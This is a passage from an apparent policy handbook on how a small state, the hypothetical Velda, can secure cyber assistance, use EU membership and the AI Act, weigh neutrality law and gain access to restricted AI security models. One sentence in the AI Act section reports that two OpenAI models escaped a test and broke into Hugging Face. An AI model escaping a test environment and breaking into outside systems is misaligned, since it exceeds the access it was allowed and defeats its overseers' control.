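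NATO has small teams that can assist an ally on request, and since 2023 allies have also been able to offer each other remote help through a shared scheme. Both add to the victim's own resources and leave the victim in charge of the response.

A group of EU countries led by Lithuania runs the Cyber Rapid Response Teams, which pool 8 to 12 specialists from the participating states. Ukraine asked for them in February 2022, and Lithuania announced their activation two days before the Russian invasion, too late for a visiting team to prepare the country for war.

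The European Union's Cyber Solidarity Act, *Regulation (EU) 2025/38* (2025), set up the newest arrangement, the EU Cybersecurity Reserve. The EU pays private security companies in advance to be available for serious incidents. According to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025), the reserve has a budget of €36 million, and users can convert unused expert days into preparation, such as testing. Velda should convert its unused days every year so that the companies learn its networks before they have to respond to an attack.

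| Arrangement | Who qualifies | Who decides | How quickly | What the helper sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO assistance | Allies, and partners case by case | The allies jointly | No public deadline; Albania's delegation took two months | What the host shows it |
| US search team | Governments that Washington agrees to help | The US and the host | No public deadline; a search can take three months | Networks the host picks; findings leave with its consent |
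| EU rapid response team | EU members, and partners on request | The participating states | Depends on whom they can spare | Systems the host opens to it |
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | EU members and bodies, and some associated countries | ENISA, after Council approval for countries outside the EU | A reply within 48 hours for members | The affected systems, seen by private staff |

A country outside the EU can get help from the Reserve only if it has an association agreement with the Digital Europe funding programme that specifically mentions the Reserve. Agence Europe's *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine* reported in May 2026 that Moldova was the only outside country to have benefited. Ukraine followed in June, according to the European Commission's *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks*, more than four years into the war.

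The Reserve is also small. If every operation cost as much as the one at RECOPE, €36 million would pay for at least 70, but Costa Rica had 27 institutions under attack in 2022 alone. There is little public evidence of how well the Reserve works. ENISA does not disclose who has used it, and Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* says Cyber Europe 2026 was the first exercise in its series to practise calling on it. In September 2026, Euronews' *Europas Cyberabwehr hat eine "Achillesferse"* reported auditors' warnings that nobody was checking whether the EU's billions for cyber defence had any effect.

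The Reserve reduces dependence on the United States in one respect, because ENISA checks that its companies are controlled by EU states or nationals, or by a few other eligible countries. But a Dutch or Polish company may still use an American AI model to read Velda's logs, and in a repeat of June 2026 it could lose that model on the day the company arrived to help. Velda should ask every helper which models it uses and whether it can work without them.

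Velda can also hire a security company on a retainer, a contract that reserves specialists' time in advance. Microsoft was among the early helpers in Albania and published a long technical account of the attack on 8 September 2022. The account helped other defenders, but a government may want a say in what its helper publishes.

### Iceland after the Americans left

Iceland has no army. Under a defence agreement signed in 1951, it hosted an American base at Keflavík, and its governments saw the fighter jets there as the visible part of the bargain. Icelandic ministers had argued for years that the jets should stay, but in March 2006 the United States told Iceland that it would withdraw them and most of the personnel. The last troops left that September. The 1951 agreement remained in force, so Iceland was still formally under American protection.

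In October 2008 Iceland's three largest banks collapsed within days of one another. The US Federal Reserve had just agreed to supply dollars to the central banks of Denmark, Norway and Sweden, but turned down Iceland's request. Britain, a NATO ally, used an anti-terrorism law to freeze the British assets of one of the banks. Iceland asked Russia for a loan. It finally got about $2.1 billion from the International Monetary Fund and promises of about $2.5 billion from its Nordic neighbours. The Faroe Islands, with fewer than 50,000 people, lent around $50 million.

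The Federal Reserve had reasonable grounds to refuse to help Iceland's banks, which had grown to many times the size of the country's economy. The United States had also never promised to rescue them. Icelanders had assumed that because the United States guarded their airspace, it would help with their banks, but the agreement between the two countries covered only defence. That agreement also would not oblige anyone to restore the OpenAI access that Iceland obtained in 2026 if a supplier or an American official withdrew it.

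By 2006 Iceland had lost its value to its protector, the United States. The Americans no longer feared Soviet bombers over the North Atlantic and wanted the aircraft based at Keflavík elsewhere. They began to use the base more in the following decade, as Russian submarines became more active again. A small state should therefore ask what its protector gets from an arrangement, and expect less help when that benefit disappears.

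### Denmark, Greenland and the ally that applies the pressure

Denmark had been one of the United States' most loyal allies and had sent troops to Iraq and Afghanistan. A 1951 treaty already let the United States keep forces in Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom. In January 2025 Donald Trump, about to return to the presidency, refused to rule out military or economic force to gain control of the island. A year later he threatened tariffs on Denmark and seven other European allies over the dispute, then dropped the threat within days and said he would not use force. The American, Danish and Greenlandic governments then held talks.

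The Danish Defence Intelligence Service wrote in its December 2025 annual assessment that the United States was using economic power to get its way and no longer ruled out military force, even against allies. Rasmus Jarlov, chair of the Danish parliament's defence committee, had said in March that buying American weapons was a security risk and that he regretted his part in choosing the F-35 fighter.

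Denmark's actions were more mixed. In June 2025 its digital affairs minister, Caroline Stage, announced that her ministry would replace Microsoft Office with the free program LibreOffice, and said it could switch back if the change proved too difficult. Copenhagen and Aarhus, the two largest cities, were also planning to rely less on Microsoft. In September the government picked a French-Italian air defence system over the American Patriot. But in June parliament had also approved an agreement giving American troops wider access to Danish bases, and in October the government decided to buy 16 more F-35s.

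The time a replacement would take helps explain these decisions. A ministry can change its word processor in a few months, while an air force trained on one fighter will need the manufacturer's parts and software for decades. Denmark has diversified where that was easy, but it still depends on the United States for its aircraft and its ultimate protection. The software change was also very small, since one ministry's documents matter far less than the cloud services that hospitals and banks rely on.

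The Danish case complicates the choice between abandonment and entrapment, because the protector itself was making the threats. Velda may still have good reason to accept American help, since Russian or criminal hackers are a much more likely threat to most small allies and an American search team may be the best available. But it could invite the Americans to search only its government email and hire a European company to search the power grid, so that no single outsider knows all its weak points.

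American help has also become less predictable for bureaucratic reasons, and even a willing partner may have nobody to send. CSC 2.0 (2026), a project that tracks American cyber policy, found that cuts to cyber diplomacy and unstable leadership at the State Department and CISA had slowed progress.

### A checklist for an agreement

Velda should settle the following points before it signs. The right-hand column lists warning signs that the agreement will not work in a crisis.

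| Point to settle | What Velda needs | Sign of an agreement on paper only |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | The duty officer at the cyber agency | A request needs a cabinet meeting or a decree |
| Response time | An answer in 12 hours, remote help in 24, people on site in 48 | It promises "solidarity" or "consultation" and gives no times |
| Powers | Permission to repair as well as investigate | The helpers may only write a report |
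| Access | A list of networks, with accounts ready but switched off | Lawyers would start on access terms after the attack |
| Evidence | Logs going back at least 18 months | Systems delete their logs after 30 days |
| Information | Rules on what leaves the country, who may publish and which AI models may read it | The helper may use any tool and keep what it finds |
| Money | Funds in this year's budget, on both sides | Payment depends on a future grant |
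| Competing requests | A guaranteed number of expert days | Everyone in the region relies on the same ten people |
| Ending it | Six months' notice, and a second helper from another country | The only helper is also the main software supplier |

Keeping logs for 18 months allows for intruders who wait as long before attacking as those in Albania did. Many organisations keep far less because storage costs money, but without older logs even an excellent team cannot tell when the intruders arrived or what they took. Velda can start storing logs before it has found a partner.

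The response times are ambitious, and a partner may refuse to promise them for every incident. Velda could accept slower help for stolen emails and insist on the full timetable for the top-tier functions in its register. It should also find out what the partner wants in return. If the partner wants a vote at the United Nations or a ban on a Chinese supplier, ministers should decide on it before an attack, because they will accept almost any terms while hospitals are offline.

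A treaty can fail because a phone number has changed, so Velda should test its agreement once a year. Its duty officer should call the partner without warning on a Sunday evening and ask for two specialists to log in to a training network. If they are not working on the network by Monday evening, Velda should plan as though it had no agreement until both sides have fixed the fault and repeated the test.

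## Using EU membership

A member of the European Union (EU) can get some outside help, such as the Cybersecurity Reserve, without negotiating for it alone. The EU has 27 members, a single market of 452 million people and common laws for companies that sell there. The European Commission proposes these laws and enforces some of them. National ministers, meeting as the Council of the EU, and the elected European Parliament adopt most of them together.

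Suppose Velda belongs to the EU. It is too small a customer to influence a frontier developer on its own. But under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company with €40 billion in revenue, that means a fine of up to €1.2 billion.

Members can also share computing power, though much of this is still only planned. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that in November the Commission expected to raise about €30 billion for seven AI gigafactories. Together they would have only about a quarter more processors than SpaceXAI's single site in Memphis. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the plan has stalled because governments disagree about the EU's 2028–2034 budget. Most small members would at best get time on a neighbour's machines.

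As an EU member, Velda pays into the EU budget and gives up some freedom of action. It has to apply laws it voted against, and it cannot offer a developer lighter rules in return for better access. The United States increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade issue, as The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes. American tariffs on EU goods would hit Veldan exporters regardless of how Velda had voted on those rules.

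Carrying out EU laws also takes staff. The AI Act gave member states until August 2025 to name a national contact point for market surveillance. By March 2026 only eight had told the Commission of one, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

### Blocking a law and passing one

An EU law usually needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 members, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. About 80 percent of EU laws pass under this rule, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*. An abstention counts as a vote against. Thirteen members can therefore block a law, however small they are. A smaller group can block it if it represents more than 35 percent of the population and has at least four members, so three large countries cannot block a law on their own.

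Estonia and Germany each have one vote in 27, or 3.7 percent. By population, Estonia counts for 0.30 percent and Germany for 18.47 percent, on the 2026 figures in *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025). The table applies those figures to five groups of opponents.

| Voting against | Members | Share of population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 13 smallest members | 13 | 9.6% | Blocked |
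| The 12 smallest members | 12 | 8.2% | Passes |
| Germany, France, Italy | 3 | 46.8% | Passes |
| Germany, France, Ireland, Estonia | 4 | 35.15% | Blocked |
| Germany, France, Ireland, Malta | 4 | 34.98% | Passes |

Most EU laws need the votes of at least 15 of the 27 members, so the 13 smallest can block one together, even though they have fewer people than Spain. If Bulgaria, the largest of them, changes sides, the law passes. A group of at least four members can also block a law if it represents more than 35% of the EU's population. If Germany, France and Ireland need a fourth opponent, Estonia is big enough, and so is Luxembourg, by 1,564 people, but Malta is too small. A large country therefore sometimes has good reason to seek the support of a very small one.

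Small members cannot pass a law by themselves, because the 15 smallest have enough votes but too little of the population (13.7 percent). Even if every member outside the five largest agrees with Velda, it still needs at least two of those five. In practice ministers usually negotiate until nearly everyone agrees, but they make more concessions to opponents who could block the law.

### Where every member has a veto

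EU foreign policy decisions, including sanctions, generally need unanimity. Since 2019 the EU has had a procedure for freezing the assets of people behind serious cyberattacks and banning them from entering. It first used this in July 2020, against Russian, Chinese and North Korean targets. Any one government can block the EU from sanctioning someone this way, so Malta has the same veto as Germany.

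A small member can use its veto on one issue to seek concessions on another, as Cyprus did in 2020. It held up EU sanctions on Belarus for weeks because it wanted the EU to act against Turkish gas drilling in waters Cyprus claimed. It gave way in October after EU leaders agreed on a stronger warning to Turkey, but not the new sanctions Cyprus had sought.

A veto is much less useful to a country that wants the EU to act. If foreign hackers shut down Velda's ports, any of the other 26 governments could block EU sanctions, perhaps because it buys gas from the hackers' home country. A reluctant government may abstain and let the others go ahead, but nobody can force it to. Velda should therefore collect its evidence in a form that other governments can check quickly, and talk to the likely objectors first.

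### Making do with few officials

In *Small States in the European Union* (2010), the political scientist Diana Panke studied how 19 smaller members cope with EU negotiations. Their officials each cover more subjects than officials from large members, often get instructions from home late, and take part less. Small states can partly make up for this by concentrating on a few subjects, working with neighbours, and asking the Commission and the country chairing the Council for information. Good technical arguments also help, particularly while the Commission is still drafting.

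Suppose Velda has three officials working on AI. It could leave the labelling of AI-generated pictures to other countries and put all three on one question, such as how national response teams get defensive models during an emergency. Working with two neighbouring countries, the officials could write a page of proposed legal text before the Commission has its own draft.

Velda could also lend a specialist to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises large models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. One more would enlarge it by almost 3 percent. The specialist would work for the Commission and could not take orders from Velda, but would come home knowing how the office works. Lending one would reduce Velda's own capacity, because it has only a handful of such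 people.

### What the AI Act requires of large models

Under the AI Act, anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it, inform companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, guard the models against theft and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models.

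Velda would not normally take on these duties by running a downloaded model such as Kimi as its fallback. Under the Commission's guidelines, Velda would generally count as a developer only if it adapted the model using more than about a third of the original training compute.

The AI Office can demand documents from a developer and get access to a model to evaluate it. The Commission can order changes to a model, restrict or withdraw it, and fine a company that refuses access. These enforcement powers apply from 2 August 2026, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

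The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. The Commission put thirteen independent experts in charge of drafting it. Nearly a thousand participants, including developers, campaigners, academics and national officials, could comment before the final version appeared in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed, while Meta refused. Participants from larger countries got no extra votes in the drafting, so a well-prepared Veldan specialist had a better chance of changing a paragraph than Velda's weight in the Council would suggest.

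| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce them |
| 24 August 2026 | The AI Office sends its first formal information requests |
| November 2026 | The Commission asks OpenAI and Anthropic for more about safety incidents |
| December 2027 | Postponed rules begin for high-risk uses, such as hiring |
| August 2028 | Postponed rules begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

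The information requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In July, before the requests went out, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, one of the parliamentarians responsible for the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to Yicai.

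In September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November it was still mainly gathering information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk 2026) describes an open letter urging the Commission to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and withdrawals. The signatories also wanted the Commission to be able to check what developers declare about themselves.

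Withdrawing a model from the market would not help a country that fears losing access to it. If the Commission took Claude Fable off the market, a Veldan hospital would be no better off than it was when an American order did so. The Act does not let the Commission make a developer keep supplying a model or overrule an American export control.

EU rules could still protect Velda if they made models safer everywhere, including the ones attackers use. Schwab and colleagues note that a developer can sell the same model worldwide and write the extra documents only for Europe, so the law may change little elsewhere. But they add that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market costs money. That cost may be modest, since Anthropic already does something similar with Fable and Mythos.

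### Five months to reach Mythos

Britain's AISI published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. The EU's institutions had no access. Politico asked eight national cyber agencies in Europe about the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test Mythos either.

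In May, OpenAI offered the Commission its own security model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, without being asked. By then the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Thirty members of the European Parliament called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to have the model. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice.

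Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco on 29 May. That weekend the company told the Commission that it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). This was almost eight weeks after the project was announced. Anthropic admitted its second group of partners in the same week, so the EU's population of 452 million does not seem to have helped it gain access much sooner than a power company or a hospital group.

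ENISA then waited more than three months to use the model. The two sides had to agree on secure access and, as heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports, on how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems. The American export order accounts for only 18 days of the delay. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Anthropic had released version 5.1 nine days earlier, but ENISA did not have it, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. OpenAI gave ENISA GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release.

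The AI Act may have helped ENISA gain access. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that in May a Commission spokesman said the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August. ENISA got access less than six weeks after those powers took effect. The Commission has not said whether the pressure made the difference, and the talks might have ended then anyway.

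ENISA's access is useful to a small member only if the agency passes on what it finds. Velda should ask it to report confirmed flaws in hospital software directly to Velda's response team. Velda could also ask ENISA to examine the country's tax system.

### Did European rules cause the exclusion?

Ieva Ilves, who advises Ukraine's digital ministry and a Finnish security company, argued in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that Europe was largely to blame for its exclusion from Anthropic's closed preview of Mythos. The AI Act's duties apply once a developer puts a model on the EU market, so by leaving European institutions out of the preview, Anthropic could perhaps avoid the paperwork, the required testing and the risk of a fine. Besides regulation, Ilves blamed Europe's lack of AI expertise and Washington's distrust of its allies.

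The Decoder points out that Anthropic had already signed the EU's code of practice, so it was hardly refusing to cooperate. The article puts more weight on the EU's lack of a testing body as capable as AISI. AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested at least 16 models. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in all, but it had lost candidates because of rigid pay and slow hiring.

OpenAI's offer is better evidence against the legal explanation, because OpenAI faced the same law and made the offer anyway. Anthropic's named launch partners were also all American, so they included no companies from Japan, Canada or Switzerland, which do not have the AI Act. In June Anthropic admitted organisations in at least seven EU countries, although the Commission's enforcement powers were only two months away. The law may have made Anthropic more cautious, but it does not explain which organisations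 Anthropic admitted and when.

Technical skill has not guaranteed Britain access either. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, though it did give it to comparable American organisations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release the same month, so this may have been a one-off decision by Anthropic.

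In *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, Farrell (2026) warned in April that Britain relied entirely on developers' goodwill, while the EU had legal powers but needed more experts. He noted that Britain could offer technical specialists double the normal civil service salary, whereas the AI Office gave its specialists yearly contracts for at most six years. Velda could support better contracts in budget talks at little cost to itself.

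### Ireland as host and chair

Ireland has 5.4 million people, or 1.2 percent of the EU's population. It is militarily neutral and outside NATO, so it cannot get AI models through the alliance and has more reason to use the EU. It also hosts the European headquarters of Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in Dublin.

Hosting these companies gave Ireland power over data protection. Under EU privacy law, a company with offices in several member states answers primarily to the regulator in the country where it has its main base. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion. Under the AI Act, the Commission supervises the makers of large models instead, so Ireland has no comparable role. Ireland's new national AI Office, whose board the government appointed in August, coordinates how the country carries out the Act, according to The Irish Times'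 *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026).

The companies also have influence over Ireland, since ten corporate groups pay more than half of its corporation tax. In 2016 the Commission ordered Ireland to collect about €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. The Irish government fought the order alongside Apple, partly to stay attractive to investors, and they lost in 2024. A host government may know developers well and still be reluctant to regulate them firmly.

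Ireland also held the presidency of the Council in the second half of 2026. The country holding it chairs most ministers' meetings and drafts compromises, so a small member can decide what the others discuss and when. That spring Cyprus, which has under a million people, had led the Council's talks with Parliament on postponing parts of the AI Act. But the chair has to appear impartial, so it cannot openly push for its own interests. The 27 members take six months each, so Ireland's turn comes once every thirteen and a half years.

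Ireland used its EU Council presidency to raise AI with other governments. It held an international AI summit in Dublin on 14 October and hosted EU leaders on 13 November for their first in-depth discussion of the subject. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, had called for it. The leaders wanted more investment and less dependence on others, but funding for the gigafactories remained unsettled.

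Ireland also chaired the AI Board, where national officials discuss how to apply the Act. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) reports that the board will now elect its chair for a two-year term. A small country with a respected candidate could therefore hold the post much longer than a presidency lasts.

None of this seems to have brought Ireland better models. ENISA gained access to Mythos during the Irish presidency, but the Commission had negotiated it. Ireland was also missing from the published list of countries that joined Glasswing in June, although that list was incomplete.

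### Norway and Iceland

Norway and Iceland are outside the EU but belong to the European Economic Area (EEA), which gives them access to the single market in return for adopting most of its laws. An official Norwegian review in 2012 found that the country had adopted about three-quarters of EU law. Both usually copy EU sanctions too. They have no vote in the Council, no commissioner and no members of the European Parliament.

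Experts from Norway and Iceland can advise the Commission while it drafts a law, which is their best chance to influence the text. The AI Act is one of the laws meant for the whole EEA. Norway and Iceland can formally refuse such a law, but the EU may then suspend the related part of the EEA agreement. In 2011 Norway said it would reject a directive opening its postal market to more competition, but a new government dropped the objection two years later.

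A country without a vote in EU bodies can still prompt them to act. In July 2023 Norway's data protection authority temporarily banned Meta from using Norwegians' behaviour to target advertising at them without their consent. It then fined the company a million kroner a day, roughly $100,000, which Meta could easily afford. The authority also asked the board of European data regulators, where it may speak but not vote, to extend the ban. In October the board instructed Ireland's regulator to impose it across the EEA.

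Norway could do this because EU privacy law already applied there and the board could bind the Irish regulator. No similar board can overrule the main regulator of large AI models. A Norwegian agency that found a dangerous flaw in a model could send the Commission its evidence and press for action, but the Commission would decide what to do in the EU.

Iceland, which is not in the EU, obtained OpenAI's security model for two of its agencies. Velda, as a member, can also apply to suppliers itself while the Commission negotiates for all member states. It should apply, because ENISA's access does not entitle Velda's own response team to use the same models.

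## Deciding whether neutrality still protects

Austria, Ireland, Malta and Switzerland are neutral, which means they have committed, by law or policy, to staying out of other countries' wars. The first three belong to the EU but stay out of military alliances, while Switzerland stays out of both the EU and NATO. A neutral state has no protector and relies on rules that stronger states have accepted, which Brady and Thorhallsson count as a kind of political shelter.

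### What the law requires

*Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers*, signed at The Hague in 1907, makes a neutral state's territory inviolable. Armies at war may not march through it, move supplies across it, recruit there or set up radio stations to reach their forces. The neutral state must stop them if they try, and may use force to do so without becoming a party to the war.

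Private trade is much freer. A neutral government need not stop its companies from selling weapons to either side or letting either side use their telegraph and telephone cables. If it restricts these things, it must apply the same restrictions to both sides. The government itself may not supply either side with weapons. Rodriguez, in *Operation RUBICON*, derives this ban from a general duty not to strengthen anyone's fighting power.

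The law of neutrality applies only during wars between states. Rodriguez adds that the fighting must reach a certain length and intensity, and that the law does not cover wars authorised by the UN Security Council. It also doesn't cover criminals or peacetime spying. Costa Rica declared itself permanently neutral in 1983, but this did not protect it from ransomware attacks by the criminal group Conti in 2022.

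A permanently neutral state also has duties in peacetime. It must not join an alliance that could oblige it to fight, and it must prepare a defence good enough to keep armies from using its territory. Most of what governments call neutrality is policy that goes beyond these duties, meant to convince other countries that the state will stay out of the next war. Switzerland acted within the law of neutrality when it adopted most of the EU's sanctions after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. But that August, Russia rejected a Swiss offer to represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, arguing that Switzerland was no longer neutral.

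### Networks, clouds and AI sold to a country at war

CCDCOE's *Neutrality* collects governments' views on how the rules of neutrality apply to computer networks. Most of these governments agree that a country at war may not attack a neutral's networks or launch attacks from them, and that the neutral must act when it learns of such an attack. Austria and France do not object to data merely passing through a neutral's networks, much as the 1907 rules allowed telegrams to pass.

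The views in the collection date from 2016 to 2024 and do not mention AI services, so a neutral government has to argue from the rules on weapons, cables and radio stations. The table sets out this argument for Velda, assuming it is neutral.

| What a country at war wants | Closest rule of 1907 | Velda's likely duty |
|---|---|---|
| To send data through Veldan cables | Public cables | May allow it, on equal terms for both sides |
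| To buy AI services from a private Veldan company | Private exports and public cables | Need not stop it; any ban must cover both sides |
| To run a closed data centre in Velda for its army | Military radio stations | Must refuse |
| To launch attacks from Veldan servers | Use of neutral territory | Must stop them once it knows |
| To get a model or an analysis from Velda's cyber agency | Government supply of war material | Must refuse if it would help in the fighting |

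One building can hold both a public cloud and a military system. In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) describes how the Pentagon's targeting system, which used Anthropic's Claude, helped planners select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. If part of that work had run in a Veldan data centre, the centre's owner could have called it an ordinary commercial service, and Iran could have replied that Velda was hosting part of an attack. Velda could reduce this risk if every data-centre licence barred all armies at war from using the site for targeting.

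Governments and lawyers disagree about several points:

- **Transit.** France accepts that an attack may pass through a neutral's systems if it has no effect there, while Denmark assumes that countries at war may not use neutral infrastructure for acts of war. An Israeli official has questioned whether the rule on territory fits networks at all, since it already works differently on land, at sea and in the air.
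- **Accidental damage.** France wants countries at war to avoid harming neutral networks. The experts behind the Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, thought that states would probably tolerate minor effects.
- **Knowledge.** Austria accepts responsibility for attacks that it should have noticed, but warns that constant monitoring could violate human rights. The Dutch government considered a permanent scanning capability necessary.

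Whether a neutral state knew about an attack matters most when that state is small. If a neutral fails to stop an attack from its territory, the victim may be entitled to act against the servers itself. AI agents could rent a Veldan server and finish an attack in three hours, before any of Velda's six specialists noticed. Dahinden warns in *Swiss Neutrality in the Age of Cyber Warfare* that simple deductions from the older law cannot settle such problems.

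Velda may buy defensive AI from a country at war, because the law of neutrality limits what a neutral state gives to the warring sides, not what it buys from them. It has to be more careful about sharing the software flaws it finds. If its agency reports a flaw to the software's maker, every user benefits, but telling only the American military about it during a war with Iran would help one side.

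### Four neutral states compared

| | Legal basis | Cooperation with NATO | Cooperation with the EU | Restricted AI models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | International recognition since 1815; constitution | Partner; belongs to the cyber centre in Tallinn | Outside the EU | On the published list of Glasswing countries |
| Austria | Constitutional law of 1955 | Partner; belongs to the centre | Member | Not on the list; ENISA has access |
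| Ireland | Mainly government policy | Partner; belongs to the centre | Member | Not on the list; ENISA has access |
| Malta | Constitution, since 1987 | Partner; outside the centre | Member, but outside the EU's defence cooperation scheme | Not on the list; ENISA has access |

Switzerland's constitution mentions neutrality but leaves the government wide discretion over it. The Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative* describes a proposal to narrow that discretion by banning cooperation with military alliances unless an attack on Switzerland was under way or imminent. On 27 September 2026, 70.1 percent of voters and every canton rejected it, according to Le News' *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026). The ban could have ended Swiss participation in the Tallinn centre. It would also have delayed cooperation with alliances until an attack was imminent,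 which is too late to train together.

Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026) reports that, after the vote, Foreign Minister Ignazio Cassis said Switzerland would keep working with partners without joining an alliance. Swissinfo's *Six takeaways from the rejection of the neutrality initiative* concludes that voters accepted that the government can adapt neutrality.

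Austria's constitutional law forbids military alliances and foreign bases, but a later provision lets the country take part in the EU's foreign and security policy even where that conflicts with neutrality. Ireland's constitution bars it only from joining a common EU defence, so a government could change most other parts of its neutrality policy without a referendum.

Malta has the most detailed neutrality rules. Its constitution bans foreign bases, with narrow exceptions, and closes its shipyards to the warships of "the two superpowers", which in 1987 meant the United States and the Soviet Union. A similar clause today might cover data centres. Italy also promised in 1980 to help defend Malta's neutrality.

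Unlike Switzerland, the three EU members can call on the EU's mutual assistance clause, which obliges all other member states to help a member under armed attack "by all the means in their power". The clause lets neutral members decide what help they give in return.

**Access to AI models.** The American order of June 2026 treated neutrals and allies alike. Alliance membership also does not explain the incomplete list of Glasswing countries, which includes Switzerland and India but not Estonia or Norway.

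Neutral states could do worse in future. TeckNexus' trade article *Anthropic Mythos Model* claims that the White House controlled access to Mythos abroad and that the European Commission had to ask its permission. Greenberg Traurig's legal guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls on the nationality of AI users. Once suppliers can reliably verify nationality, Washington could exempt allies such as Norway from an order restricting access, but not neutral states such as Austria.

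### Why Finland and Sweden joined NATO

Finland and Sweden stopped calling themselves neutral in the 1990s, around the time they joined the EU, but remained outside NATO. They trained with the alliance and bought compatible equipment. Finnish governments also spoke of a "NATO option", meaning Finland could apply to join if its security got worse.

In December 2021 Russia demanded that NATO stop admitting members, which would have removed Finland and Sweden's option to join. Two months later it invaded Ukraine, a NATO partner but not a member. NATO countries sent Ukraine weapons and money but no troops to fight. Finland, which shares a 1,340-kilometre border with Russia, saw how much help a partner could expect. Finnish support for membership rose from under 30 percent in January 2022 to 76 percent in May. Sweden had planned its defence closely with Finland and did not want to be left outside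 NATO alone.

Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO on 18 May 2022. Finland joined after almost 11 months, but Sweden waited almost 22 because Turkey and Hungary delayed its entry. Britain and others promised to help both countries in the meantime, but neither had NATO's guarantee until it joined.

The main reason for joining NATO does not apply to AI. Finland and Sweden gained the protection of Article 5, but no treaty guarantees access to an AI model. Article 5 also does little against the smaller attacks that make up most cyber incidents, as Albania found.

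Finland could apply quickly to join NATO because it had spent decades making its forces compatible with the alliance's. A neutral state that may one day want an ally's help against a cyberattack can prepare in the same way, without giving up neutrality, by using common log formats, vetting its staff to the ally's standard and taking part in exercises.

### The Crypto AG case

For decades many governments trusted Crypto AG, a supplier of cipher machines, partly because it was Swiss. Boris Hagelin, a Swede, founded the company in the canton of Zug in 1952. He had already reached an informal understanding with American intelligence, which National Security Archive (2020) traces to a 1951 meeting with the cryptographer William Friedman in Washington. Hagelin agreed to sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved.

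From 1967 American intelligence designed the inner workings of Crypto AG's machines, and the company made at least two versions of each, one secure and one rigged. In June 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company. They controlled its hiring, designs and sales. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

**How the machines were weakened.** A cipher machine of this type adds a stream of seemingly random characters, k, to a message, m, to produce the coded text, c. The receiver's machine generates the same stream and subtracts it. In a good machine the stream is so long that it never repeats in practice. If it does repeat, an eavesdropper can subtract one coded text from another:

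c₁ − c₂ = (m₁ + k) − (m₂ + k) = m₁ − m₂

The stream cancels out, leaving a mixture of two ordinary texts that an analyst can often separate. Crypto AG's rigged machines produced streams that looked random but had patterns the Americans knew how to exploit. According to Rodriguez, they could break a message in seconds instead of the months it might otherwise have taken. A customer would have had trouble noticing, because the rigged machine worked normally and at some point differed from the secure one only in its inner workings and the colour of its case.

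More than 120 governments bought the machines. Rodriguez lists 62 of them that are named in the CIA's secret history, including Iran, Iraq, Argentina, Egypt, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. Under the original agreement, only NATO members, Sweden and Switzerland could buy secure machines, though over time some allies got rigged ones too. Austria and Ireland, both neutral, were also customers but did not qualify for the secure version.

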